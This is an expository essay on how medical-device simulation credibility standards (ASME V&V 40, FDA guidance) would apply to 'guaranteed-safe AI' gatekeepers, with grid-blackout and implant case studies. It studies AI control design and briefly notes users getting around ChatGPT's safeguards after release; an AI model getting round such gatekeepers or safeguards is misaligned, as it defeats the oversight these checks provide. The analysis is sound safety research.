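# Credibility requirements for a world model that alone decides whether an AI may act, when an error would be catastrophic

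## Simulation credibility and AI systems that may act only with a proof

Model credibility is the trust, based on all available evidence, in a computer model's predictions for a stated purpose. The idea comes from engineering, where simulations now replace or shorten many physical tests. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging whether a simulation is credible enough to support a decision about a medical device. Its central principle is that the evidence for a model should increase with how much the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

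Some AI researchers have proposed designs, known as guaranteed-safe AI, in which an AI system could act only when a mathematical proof shows that the action is safe according to a model of the world. If nothing else checks the action and a mistake could be catastrophic, the decision depends on the model as much as any decision could, and the potential harm is close to the maximum.

### Checking a simulation

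A simulation model is a set of equations, with values for their parameters, that a computer solves to predict how some real thing will behave. For example, the designer of an artificial knee wants to know whether its tibial tray will crack. The tray is the metal plate that sits on top of the shin bone and carries the patient's weight. The equations for elastic metal relate the load on the tray to the stress inside it (force per unit of area), but nobody can solve them exactly for such an irregular shape. Engineers instead use finite element analysis, in which software divides the tray into many small blocks, solves an approximate version of the equations for all of them together, and produces a map of the stress.

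Verification is the check that the computer has solved the equations correctly, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a webinar on its guidance to medical device manufacturers. It consists of looking for software bugs and estimating the numerical error that comes from dividing a continuous object into blocks. An engineer might halve the size of the blocks and see whether the predicted stress changes; if it barely does, the blocks were small enough. None of this requires observing a real tray, so a perfectly verified model can still have the wrong equations.

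Validation compares a simulation with reality, so it needs measurements. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Finite Element Analysis (FEA) of Metallic Orthopaedic Total Knee* (2019), a standards body's procedure for simulating this part, reports one such comparison, in which a laboratory used strain gauges to measure the stress at two locations on a tray. The simulated stress was 6.8% below the measured value at one location and 3.1% above it at the other. That is decent agreement, but the larger error is in the dangerous direction, since the metal bore more stress than the model predicted. ASTM also warns that the loading inside a patient will generally differ from the loading in its procedure, and it excludes the prediction of fatigue strength, the metal's resistance to cracking under repeated loads. Good agreement at two locations under one prescribed load is therefore weak evidence about how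 the tray will hold up over twenty years of use in a patient.

Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off a prediction could be, given everything the engineers do not know exactly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulation predicts a peak stress of 400 megapascals and that the alloy tolerates 500. If the prediction is again 6.8% below the true stress, the true stress is about 429. If a heavy patient then loads the tray 20% more than the engineers assumed, the stress rises roughly in proportion, to about 515. The tray is then over its limit, even though the software had no bugs and the validation went well.

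Whether such a model is good enough depends on its context of use, meaning its exact role and scope in answering one stated question. In a worked example of the standard published by ASME (2026), the model is used only to identify the worst-case size in a family of tibial trays, which engineers then put through a fatigue test. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, describes the assessment as combining modelling with physical testing. A bad model could pick the wrong size, but engineers still test a physical tray before a surgeon implants one.

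The ASME standard bases model risk on two factors. Model influence is how much the model counts in the decision compared with all other evidence, and decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. In the FDA's examples, influence may be low when animal tests also bear on the question and high when the simulation is the only source of information, while consequence ranges from minor inconvenience for a patient to serious injury or death. The standard uses a matrix to combine the two factors into a level of model risk, which determines how rigorous the evidence must be.

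### The three parts of guaranteed-safe AI

The AI proposals respond to a limit of testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers can find unsafe behaviour but cannot show that none is left. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. For AI systems that could do serious damage, the paper calls for the kind of quantitative assurance that regulators demand of aircraft and nuclear plants, and proposes to get it from three components.

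The first is a world model, a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI took a given action. Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide. A black-box simulator learned from data ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models with a formal proof that they are faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still.

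Current AI research usually uses "world model" in a different sense, to mean an internal representation that a system learns in order to predict what it will observe next. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) explains why predicting observations well is not enough for safety assurance. A model may learn that poor visibility is correlated with collisions without representing how worsening visibility affects safety. This problem applies to every decision by a model that must approve actions, because each approval depends on a claim about what the action would cause.

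Next comes a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives a sample. It takes the probability that the AI's controller harms somebody who would have gone unharmed if the AI had done nothing, and requires

P(harm under the AI's control, and no harm if the AI does nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

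That is one chance in ten thousand. The world model computes the probability in the formula. Nobody has measured it from real events, so it is only as accurate as the model.

The last component is the verifier, which proves that an action meets the specification, relative to the world model. Finding such a proof may be extremely hard, so the plan is for a powerful AI to search for it and write a certificate, a record detailed enough for a much simpler program to check. Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, because the checker can be a few hundred lines of code that people understand completely.

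A proof "relative to the world model" shows that the action satisfies the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. It does not show that the world behaves that way. In the terms used for the knee implant, the proof completes verification, but validation still has to be done. The specification can also be wrong. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), which proposes attaching checkable certificates to the actions of AI agents, acknowledges that a certificate cannot show that the encoded condition reflects real safety requirements.

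Faster provers do not help with either gap. ARIA has changed its programme's direction since 2024, but in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis from May 2026, Ammann observes that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. The world model is the largest of those assumptions.

In the original proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the world model by supposing that it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A proof covering *n* steps then supports a belief of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the AI will stay within its specification in reality. If ε is one in a million and the AI makes one decision every five minutes, this lower bound falls to about 90% after a year, or 105,120 steps. The actual probability may be higher, since a model can be wrong without anyone coming to harm, but 90% is far below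 what most people would understand by "guaranteed".

They also answer critics who think the world is too complicated to model, arguing that every strategy for safe AI rests on some beliefs about the world and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right, and it is an advantage because outsiders can inspect and attack an explicit assumption, although making an assumption explicit does not make it more likely to be true.

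### One action through the gatekeeper

Dalrymple calls the world model, specification and verifier together a gatekeeper, a system that must approve an AI's action before the AI can carry it out. Its intended uses include electricity grids. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion over 2022/3, according to ARIA (2024). PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* project aims to extend its software for coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries so that it can run the gatekeeper workflow.

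Suppose an AI system that helps run a national grid detects a slow oscillation, with power swinging back and forth between regions. To damp it, the AI proposes connecting some internal lines and changing the operating mode of a direct-current link to a neighbouring country.

1. The AI submits the exact change: which lines, which mode, at what moment. It has no access to the switches.
2. The world model takes the state of the grid and the proposed change and gives the range of ways in which flows and voltages could develop. Measurements are never exact, so the proof will have to cover a whole family of plausible starting conditions. Teams of people have audited the model beforehand, because it serves as the "root of trust" for everything that follows.
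3. The specification fixes what is acceptable. It might require that the oscillation dies out, that voltages stay within their limits, and that the probability of a cascade of disconnections stays below one in ten thousand.
4. A proof-searching AI looks for an argument that the change meets the specification from every starting condition in the family, and writes the argument out as a certificate.
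5. The checker goes through the certificate and accepts or rejects it.
6. If the checker accepts, the switches move. If it rejects the certificate, or time runs out, a backup controller takes over, one that an earlier proof has already shown to be capable of bringing the grid back to a safe state.

In Dalrymple's main diagram, the proof is done once, before deployment, and covers a whole controller. In the step-by-step variant described above, the verifier works while the system is running. Both depend on the world model in the same way.

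Human operators made changes of this kind on 28 April 2025. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* recounts that they responded to oscillations by reducing exports from Spain to France, coupling lines in the south of Spain and switching the mode of the link between the two countries. These measures reduced the oscillations but also raised the voltage. At 12:33, some ten minutes after the second oscillation, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the expert panel's findings by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes many interacting factors besides those measures, among them gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected in a cascade. The panel called the event the first of its kind. A world model could represent the oscillations well and the voltage control of generators badly, in which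 case an approval based on it could be wrong even if the proof had no flaws.

Such a case is a false approval, in which the world model implies that an unsafe action is safe. Grid engineers met the same kind of error in August 1996. In their simulations of conditions on the western North American grid, oscillations faded away. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues, 2014) compares the simulated curve with the recorded one. The real oscillation did not fade, and the blackout that followed affected more than seven million people. In *Model Validation for the August 10,1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) simulated the events with the standard data for that grid, and the results disagreed with the recordings. They had to add to the model and modify its data to get agreement. A gatekeeper using the unrepaired model might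 well have certified the grid as stable, and no proof checker would have detected the error.

Silverstein and colleagues report that the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission network in the Pacific Northwest, found that 60 to 70% of the power-plant models it tested did not accurately predict how the plants behaved in real disturbances. Grid models have improved since, in large part because engineers now measure plants continuously and check every major disturbance for mismatches between the models and what happened. This is how validation should work, but it requires repeated disturbances from which the grid and the people who depend on it recover.

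### Taking the standard outside medicine

ASME wrote its standard for medical devices, so applying it to gatekeepers is an extension. The FDA guidance that builds on the standard covers models derived from physical or other first principles and excludes standalone machine learning, so it would not cover a world model learned entirely from data. The FDA also notes that the standard implicitly assumes validation by well-controlled bench tests. A laboratory can load a tibial tray until it breaks, but it can't do the same to a country's grid, and an action that nobody has ever taken is even harder to test.

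The argument for extending this reasoning to AI is that none of it is specific to medicine. A gatekeeper's approval is a decision based on a model, so one can ask what other evidence could have changed it and what happens if it is wrong. The answers depend on the system's design. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the AI at run time for signs that the world model is inaccurate, keeping a trustworthy backup system, and using several layers of defence. They therefore do not advise letting a world model decide alone. That limiting case of their proposal arises if the other layers are missing or rely on the same mistaken model.

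Under the ASME standard, the credibility a model needs rises with its influence and with the consequence of an error. How much credibility would a model need if its approval alone decided whether an AI system could take an action that could be catastrophic?

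## How the ASME standard sets the credibility a model needs

The ASME standard gives engineers a procedure for working out how credible a particular model needs to be, rather than setting one level for every model. The procedure begins with the question they want to answer and ends with a judgement about whether the evidence is good enough. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) sets out the steps and discusses which kinds of model they suit.

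### From a question to a level of risk

The first step is to write down the question of interest, the specific thing somebody has to decide. The FDA advises that this question be narrow and about the real world rather than the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but engineers can test whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst loading they expect. For the grid gatekeeper, "Is this AI safe?" would also be too broad, while "Will connecting these lines now keep every voltage within its limits?" would be narrow enough.

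Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, start from two questions of this kind. A rib bone plate is a titanium strip that a surgeon fixes across a broken rib. Manufacturers test it by resting it on two rollers and pressing down on it with two more. A manufacturer that already sells a plate with eight holes may want to add versions with ten and twelve, so the first question is whether the longer plates would perform worse in this bending test. The manufacturer may also want to sell plates already curved to fit the rib, and the second question is whether the model can predict how those will perform.

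Next, the engineers define the context of use, which covers what the model will calculate, how they will use the result and what other evidence bears on the question. For the longer plates, Park and Lee specify that simulation is the only evidence, with no physical tests of the new designs. For the curved plates, engineers also bend real specimens, and the decision relies mainly on those tests. The model is the same in both cases, but Park and Lee grade its influence high for the longer plates and medium for the curved ones.

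The FDA emphasises that decision consequence does not depend on the model. Engineers ask what would happen if the answer to the question were wrong, whatever evidence had led to it. Park and Lee rate the consequence as medium for both questions, because a plate that bends or breaks inside a patient could cause an injury or a second operation, which the ASME standard treats as moderate harm.

Viceconti and colleagues define consequence by the severity of the outcome alone, while the FDA recommends that manufacturers also consider its probability, following the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Under the FDA's approach, a very bad outcome could get a lower grade for consequence if engineers think it is improbable. This is sensible for a type of implant with a long record of use, but the reasoning is circular if the probability estimate comes from the model being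 assessed.

The matrix then combines the two grades into a level of model risk. Park and Lee's version has five levels: low, low-medium, medium, medium-high and high. The model risk is medium-high for the longer plates and medium for the curved plates.

In *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation* (2026), Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues assess a lower-risk model. Mechanical ventilators support patients who cannot breathe adequately on their own, and some automate weaning, the gradual withdrawal of that support. The model simulates a patient's lungs, gas exchange and control of breathing so that developers can test an automated weaning protocol before involving any patient. Hennigs and colleagues grade the model's influence as medium because the decision about the protocol's safety would also draw on bench tests, studies in living subjects and clinical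 data. They grade the consequence as low because alarms, clinicians and later testing should prevent a mistaken simulation from harming anyone.

| Context of use | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk | Largest error accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer rib plates, simulation only (Park and Lee) | High | Medium | Medium-high | 5% |
| Curved rib plates, with physical tests (Park and Lee) | Medium | Medium | Medium | 10% |
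| Automated weaning, before patient use (Hennigs and colleagues) | Medium | Low | Medium-low | 10% on average, or an alternative criterion |

In the ventilator case, the later tests lower the model's influence, because they provide other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision, because they should stop a bad protocol from reaching patients. Lowering the influence seems right. Lowering the consequence is harder to reconcile with the FDA's advice to consider a wrong answer based on all the evidence, because a patient could come to harm if the bench tests and clinical data were misleading too. Hennigs and colleagues could reply that the decision they have in mind is only whether to go on to the next stage of testing, and that an error there hurts nobody as long as the next stage works. That is fair, but it makes the low grade depend on safeguards outside the model. A gatekeeper whose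 approval immediately moves the switches has no next stage of testing, so its designers could not use this argument.

None of the three contexts of use is in the highest-risk cell. A world model that alone decides whether an AI may take a potentially catastrophic action would be in that cell. A simulation that served as the only evidence for a high-risk implant would be in or near it too, and the FDA's specialists said that approving an implant on that basis was possible in theory.

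### Credibility factors and their gradations

The standard divides credibility into credibility factors, each covering one activity that engineers can carry out more or less thoroughly. Park and Lee use 23 factors: five for verification, sixteen for validation and two for applicability.

The verification factors cover software quality, accuracy on problems with a known exact solution, the error from dividing the object into blocks, solver settings and user mistakes. In the rib plate study, the software's result was within 0.704% of an exact solution. Park and Lee then tried five block sizes between 1 mm and 0.25 mm and chose 0.3 mm, because reducing the size further to 0.25 mm changed the peak stress by only 0.57%.

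Some validation factors concern the model itself, including its simplifying assumptions and its inputs. Park and Lee varied the inputs slightly and found that one of the distances between the rollers had the largest effect on the predicted stiffness. Changing that distance by 0.1% changed the stiffness by about 0.25%. Other factors concern the physical test: how many samples the engineers used, how varied the samples were, how many loading conditions they tried and how precise their measurements were. The rest concern the comparison between test and simulation, including how closely the two agree and whether the engineers accounted for uncertainty in both.

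Applicability is how relevant all this testing is to the context of use. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how bone changes around the stem of an artificial hip. Engineers may validate it by measuring strain on a synthetic bone in a laboratory under a few fixed loads. But the model is meant to predict what happens in patients whose bones differ in density and who walk, climb stairs and stumble. The further these conditions are from the tested ones, the less the model's agreement with the laboratory measurements supports its prediction.

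The applicability factors do not catch a related mistake, which is defining the wrong context of use. Engineers might underestimate how many steps a patient takes in a year, for instance, and then show that the model suits the context they wrote down. Viceconti and colleagues point out that a perfectly credible model can then lead to incorrect conclusions. For a gatekeeper, the equivalent would be a list of possible grid conditions that leaves out the one that occurs.

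For each factor the standard offers a gradation, a short scale of increasingly rigorous activities with between two and four grades. The gradation for the number of test samples, as the FDA presents it, is:

- (a) The engineers used a single sample.
- (b) They used multiple samples, but not enough to be statistically relevant.
- (c) They used a statistically relevant number of samples.

Model risk determines which grade to aim for. A medium risk, for example, can justify the middle grade. Risk levels don't always correspond to grades one to one, because there are five levels of risk and often only three grades. For risks that fall between two grades, the FDA's specialists suggested the higher one as a default but said that a manufacturer could try to justify any grade. They also expected some factors to be graded above the overall level of risk and others below it.

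Park and Lee aimed for grade b or c on factors with three grades and for c or d on factors with four. They prepared five plates for the bending test, but one slipped in the apparatus, so the number of samples fell to four and was graded b. Since they tested under only one loading condition, they gave themselves an a, the lowest grade, for both the number and the range of test conditions. The variety of their samples also fell short, with a b on a scale that goes up to d. In total, three of the 23 factors missed the target, which was based on the model's risk.

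They explain that they assigned lower grades for the numbers of samples and test conditions to keep the goals in proportion to the available evidence. They deserve credit for saying so openly, and lowering the goals may do little harm for a plate under a well-understood bending load. But it reverses the logic of the standard, in which the risk determines how much evidence is necessary. If engineers can lower the goal when evidence is scarce, the requirement is weakest for whatever is hardest to test. The designers of a gatekeeper would be strongly tempted to do the same for actions that nobody has ever taken.

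### Which models the procedure suits

Viceconti and colleagues explain why this way of building credibility works for physics-based models. Let *O* be what really happens and *Ô* what the model predicts. The error is then a sum of three parts:

O − Ô = α + ε + ν

Here α comes from noise in the data that engineers feed into the model, ε from equations that do not fully capture reality, and ν from solving those equations approximately. Validation is meant to reveal ε, but an experiment shows only the total error. To isolate ε, engineers must assume that α averages to zero over many experiments and that ν is much smaller than ε. Verification is meant to justify the second assumption. Without verification, the errors from a programming mistake and a wrong equation could partly cancel, and the model could match the experiments by luck.

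Hennigs and colleagues checked units and conservation laws and tested the main parts of the ventilator model, but they had not finished the systematic verification. They accept that their validation results depend on the code being correct, and that they will have to re-evaluate all of those results once verification is complete.

The assumption that matters most for applicability is that ε stays small and fairly constant over a wide range of conditions and then grows gradually. Park and Lee's results fit this pattern. Their model was within about 3% of the measured stiffness and yield force while the titanium still sprang back after each load. The error grew to about 7% once the plate had bent permanently, because they had simplified how the metal behaves beyond that point. An engineer who tests near the edge of the reliable range can see such an error growing.

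In a model of a power grid, however, a small error can lead to much larger ones. Protection equipment disconnects a generator when the voltage rises above a threshold, so a model that slightly underestimates the voltage can miss the disconnection, and everything it predicts afterwards may be wrong. A world model of the grid could therefore do well in every test and fail badly just outside the tested range, even if it was built entirely from physical laws.

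Viceconti and colleagues think the assumptions have no basis for models that learn from data alone, since such models generally do not rely on prior knowledge of how the system works. Engineers can assess these models only by induction from past performance, so the paper describes them as "never truly validated" and mentions continuous testing as a response. For models that mix known mechanisms with fitted components, it advises never trusting a prediction outside the range of validated inputs. This rule would be hard to apply to a gatekeeper, because an AI system that is good at finding new solutions will often propose actions outside that range.

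The FDA's guidance of November 2023 extends the ASME procedure to cases where a controlled bench test is impractical. It sets out nine steps and eight categories of evidence. Besides submitting bench tests, manufacturers can compare the model's results with animal or clinical data, or compare a range of simulated patients with statistics for a real population. They can also argue that the model's assumptions are plausible, or show emergent behaviour, where the model reproduces a known phenomenon that nobody programmed into it. In the ventilator model, for example, pressure builds up when a patient has no time to breathe out fully, although no equation specifies this effect directly. Manufacturers may define their own factors and gradations for these kinds of evidence.

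This flexibility makes the framework usable for more models, perhaps including some world models, but the additional evidence varies in strength. Hennigs and colleagues gave the ventilator model its highest scores for plausibility, which they judged from the literature and expert opinion. They gave it one of its lowest scores for the comparison with individual patients, which included four people. Plausible equations are reassuring, but the 1996 grid model also had them and was still wrong.

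The FDA states that its guidance consists of recommendations and is not legally binding. The guidance does not cover pure machine learning, so the FDA recommends that manufacturers whose simulations combine physics with learned components separate the two as far as possible and assess the learned components by other means. A different FDA centre handles drugs, and its 2025 draft guidance does set out steps for assessing the credibility of AI models.

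### Judging whether the evidence is enough

The last step is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. The FDA recommends doing this before the work starts, to check that the planned evidence would suffice if everything went as expected, and again when the results are in. If the evidence misses one of the goals, the manufacturer can still argue that the model is good enough, based partly on how close the predictions are to the safety limit. For example, a 7% error in the stress on an implant hardly matters if the predicted stress is half of what the metal can bear.

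Park and Lee's results show how much this leaves to judgement. All five quantities they compared were within the 5% limit. The largest error was in the force needed to bend the plate by 10 mm, which the model underestimated by 4.74%. They also applied a stricter check, which tests whether the known uncertainties in the measurements and inputs could explain the disagreement, and two of the five quantities failed it. For the force at 10 mm, the disagreement was 2.2 times what the uncertainties could explain, so the model must be somewhat wrong there. Park and Lee attribute this failure to the simplified description of titanium, and the other to the way the test standard calculates bending strength. They accepted the model because the errors were still below 5%.

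The agreement is also slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Park and Lee used the same experimental averages to choose the model's friction value and to validate the model. The model needs a value for the friction between plate and rollers, and they chose 0.1 after comparing several values with those averages. The FDA describes validation as a test against data independent of those used to create the model, and these data were not fully independent. With a friction value of 0.2, the predicted yield force would have been 7% too high, which is outside the limit.

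For the curved plates, the largest error was 7%, within the limit of 10%. For the longer plates, the model predicted that adding holes would change performance by less than 0.2%. This is believable because the rollers press on the same short stretch of the plate however long it is. Park and Lee still conclude that the longer plates would need physical tests before the simulation could serve as stand-alone evidence. They had defined this context of use as one in which simulation was the only evidence, so by their own account the model could not yet be used for it.

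Hennigs and colleagues gave their evidence 79 ratings across nine tests, from 1 (weak) to 4 (very good), with a mean of 2.15. They warn that such scores are partly subjective and use them only as an aid to their broader judgement that the model is good enough for a medium-low risk. For decisions with more at stake, they would want many more patients, validation on data from elsewhere and tests with real ventilator hardware. The average alone could not have established that the model was good enough, because a high rating for plausibility does not make up for untested code.

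An FDA specialist said that even the ASME standard does not prescribe how to quantify a model's final credibility. He said that it often comes down to a justification, which is sometimes somewhat subjective. The FDA's slides likewise list the specific level of credibility a submission needs as outside the scope of the guidance.

### Why the top grade is not an error rate

The top grade on every factor therefore shows that a model has been through the most rigorous activities on the list, but not that its error rate is known and low enough. Suppose one world model gives a false approval once in every hundred decisions and another once in every ten million. Both could have well-tested software, a statistically relevant number of test samples and satisfactory agreement in every comparison, so the standard would place them on the same level.

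The percentages in the rib plate study do not contradict this, because they limit the size of the errors under test conditions, not the frequency of wrong decisions. Park and Lee take these limits, 5% and 10%, from the standard's own gradation for agreement. The real plates yielded at an average of 111 newtons and the model predicted 114, an error of less than 3%. If a regulator required 90 newtons (an invented figure), this error would be harmless. If the requirement were 112, the model would always approve a plate that fails it.

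The gradation for test samples has a similar gap, because a "statistically relevant" number depends on what the engineers want to find out. Four plates may be enough for a decent estimate of average stiffness if the plates are all much alike. But if one plate in a thousand had a hidden defect, a sample of four would miss it 99.6% of the time, and a sample of thirty would miss it 97% of the time. Thirty plates might well earn the top grade for a question about averages, but they would probably miss the rare failures that a gatekeeper's designers would be asking about.

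The standard is not meant to produce an error rate, and most medical devices may not need one. Designers leave a margin of safety, other tests usually contribute to the decision, and a regulator can withdraw a device if patients report failures. A numerical target would also invite false precision, because nobody could measure the error rate of most simulations with any confidence. These are good arguments for an artificial knee, but they weaken as the model's influence and the possible harm increase. In the highest-risk cell, there is no other test to rely on and perhaps no opportunity to learn from the first failure.

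NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), first developed after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, also uses a matrix of influence and consequence to assess how critical a simulation is. It contains 43 requirements and is highly recommended for simulations that support critical decisions. It specifies what engineers must do and report, but each project defines its own acceptance criteria, which a NASA technical authority must approve. A critical simulation therefore gets more scrutiny but does not have to meet a universal limit on how often it may be wrong.

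The 2024 revision did separate the assessment of a model's capability from the assessment of its results in each use. For each use, NASA now looks at where the inputs came from, how uncertain the results are and how much they change when the assumptions do. This would be useful for gatekeepers because a world model could be sound in general and still be unreliable for one unusual action, which a single assessment before deployment would not reveal. The accompanying handbook, NASA (2026), has added guidance on applying the standard to AI models, though that section takes up only about two of its 175 pages.

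Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for the US nuclear arsenal, published its Predictive Capability Maturity Model in 2007. It rates a simulation from 0 to 3 on each of six elements, including code verification, validation and the treatment of uncertainty. Level 3 is meant for high-consequence decisions based on simulation, so it comes close to describing the highest-risk cell. To reach level 3 in validation, engineers must measure the simulation's accuracy for all the important outputs under conditions directly relevant to the application, and independent experts must review the work. That is more demanding than anything in the rib plate or ventilator study. However, Sandia's report states that the ratings do not assess whether the predictions are accurate enough for the application.

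## What it means for a model to have total influence

The FDA rates a simulation's influence as high when the simulation is the only source of information for a decision. This is the top rating on a coarse scale, so it covers a range of cases. For example, a reviewer who has only simulation results for an implant still knows something about metals and earlier implants, and can refuse approval if the results look odd. Total influence is the extreme case, in which nothing independent of the model can change the decision.

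To make this exact, let *m* stand for everything the world model reports about a proposed action, including its predicted probabilities and safety margins. The model has total influence if, for every *m* that counts as an approval,

P(action goes ahead | *m*, action is unsafe) = P(action goes ahead | *m*, action is safe).

The vertical bar means "given". For any report from the model, an unsafe action is exactly as likely to go ahead as a safe one, because nothing after the approval depends on whether the action is really safe.

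The formula closes a loophole in the verbal definition. Suppose an operator cancels a tenth of all approved actions at random. The operator is independent of the model and changes some decisions, but safe and unsafe approved actions have the same 90% chance of going ahead, so the model's influence is still total. If an engineer instead takes a separate measurement that stops half of the unsafe actions and 1% of the safe ones, the probabilities are 50% and 99%, and the influence is no longer total. The practical test of any additional check is therefore whether it could reveal a false approval.

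### Only evidence, only barrier, automatic action

People who say a model decides alone may mean that it is the only evidence, that it is the only barrier against harm, or that its output triggers the action automatically. In a gatekeeper, all three are often true, but some can be true without the others.

A model has total influence over a decision when it provides the only evidence about whether the action is safe. This can happen even when a person makes the final decision. If an engineer studies the model's report for an hour before approving the action, but has no other evidence about whether it is safe, the decision still depends entirely on the model.

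A decision can also be automated without giving the model total influence. Power lines sag when they get hot, so a grid operator might install an automatic switch that moves only if the world model approves and a sensor on the line shows a safe temperature. No human is involved, but the sensor could catch an approval based on an underestimate of the line's temperature. Automation matters mainly because it leaves less time to gather independent evidence, especially if the system makes a decision every few minutes.

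A model is the only barrier if nothing can prevent the harm once the model has approved the action. Suppose the world model alone decides whether to connect a line, but protection equipment would disconnect it before any damage occurred. The model still has total influence over the decision to connect, but the equipment lowers the consequence of a wrong decision. A run-time monitor that could cancel the action before it took effect would lower the model's influence instead.

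A model is in the highest-risk cell only if it is both the sole evidence and, at least for the worst outcomes, the sole barrier.

### When the model is the device

Specialists at the FDA's webinar distinguished between simulating an implant to submit the results as evidence about it and selling software that contains the model, such as a program that builds a simulation of each patient from scans. Finn Donaldson, who leads a team of device reviewers, said that if "the model is the device", its influence is generally much higher and the FDA might expect more credibility.

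With an ordinary submission, reviewers can examine the particular simulation results on which the decision depends. Pras Pathmanathan of the FDA explained that if the model is inside the device, they must also assess how reliable it will be on patients whose data nobody has seen yet. Auditors of a gatekeeper's world model would face the same problem, because they would finish before the AI proposed most of the actions the model must evaluate.

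A model that is itself the medical device can still have less than total influence. Pathmanathan put influence towards the lower end if the software advises a clinician who should also use other information, and at the high end if its output alone determines the patient's therapy. Donaldson thought that approving a device in the highest-risk class entirely on simulation would put influence at the maximum and consequence at or near it. He expected approval based on both clinical and simulated data to be easier, but still hard.

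### A learned model as sole determinant

The closest official example for a learned model is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs. The FDA took its concepts of context of use and model risk from the ASME standard, and noted that ASME developed the standard for physics-based models. This is a useful precedent for applying the standard's idea of risk to world models that learn from data.

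One of the FDA's two hypothetical examples concerns Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. Some participants turned out to be at low risk, so the company now wants an AI model to predict each person's risk from laboratory values and other baseline data. Those classed as low-risk would go home. The FDA considers the model's influence high because the model would be the "sole determinant" of how staff monitor a participant. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because someone sent home by mistake could have the reaction where proper treatment may not be available. The model risk is therefore high.

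If staff follow the model's output strictly, the model has total influence. Nothing in the example could reveal, before a participant leaves, that the model wrongly classed them as low-risk. But outpatient monitoring is a further safeguard, and might catch a reaction at home in time. The doctors running the trial could also stop sending people home after the first serious mistake. If a gatekeeper approved a catastrophic action, people might not get that chance.

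In the other example, a factory fills vials with Drug B, an injectable medicine, and an AI system checks the fill level in images of every vial. The FDA rates the consequence of an error as high, since a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the factory also independently measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall model risk is medium.

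Whether the sample makes the model's influence low depends on the kind of error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch has 10,000 vials and the factory measures 20. If a faulty nozzle underfills a tenth of the vials and the AI misses it, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one bad vial. If the AI misses a single bad vial, the sample has only a 0.2% chance of including it. The model therefore has modest influence over errors that affect much of a batch and almost total influence over isolated ones. A single grade for influence doesn't show this difference, which would matter a great deal for a gatekeeper if one rare false approval could be catastrophic.

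For high-risk models, the FDA recommends stricter performance criteria than for low-risk ones and may ask for more information. But the FDA ends both examples after grading the risk, so it gives no figure for how often the model for Drug A may be wrong.

The guidance is not binding and has been slow to become final. On its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the FDA says it drew on experience with over 500 submissions containing AI components between 2016 and 2023, but it still calls the document a draft. Drug Discovery News listed it as pending in July 2026. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had both left, although the acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now led the FDA's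 agency-wide work on AI.

### Influence as a matter of degree

Fakhouri has since moved to Parexel, a company that runs clinical trials, and helped apply the draft to a case in which influence varies. *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues, 2026) considers trials that randomly assign participants to a drug or a control group. An AI model uses data collected before the trial to predict how each participant would do in the control group. Adjusting the analysis for these predictions removes some of the variation between participants, so the trial needs fewer of them. In a simple version, if the correlation between predictions and outcomes is ρ, the trial needs about (1 − ρ²) times as many participants as it would without the adjustment. With a correlation of 0.5, a trial that would have needed 1,000 participants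 would need about 750.

If the model predicts worse than expected, the smaller trial has less power, which is the probability of detecting a real benefit. Smith and colleagues therefore grade the model's influence by the size of the reduction in participants. Suppose a trial with 1,000 participants has 90% power and the model's predictions turn out to be useless. With 950 participants, power falls to about 88%, which hardly matters. With 750, it falls to about 80%, so the chance of missing a real benefit doubles from 10% to 20%.

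Smith and colleagues rate the consequence as low because randomisation still protects the validity of the results and the company bears the risk of a failed trial. This rating is a little generous, since patients also lose if an effective drug fails its trial. Three of the four authors also work for Unlearn.AI, which develops such models. But their main point about influence is sound. They also suggest comparing the predictions with the outcomes partway through the trial, without revealing who received the drug, and recruiting more participants if the match is poor. Because the model did not produce these outcomes, the comparison can show that it is wrong while there is still time to correct the decision.

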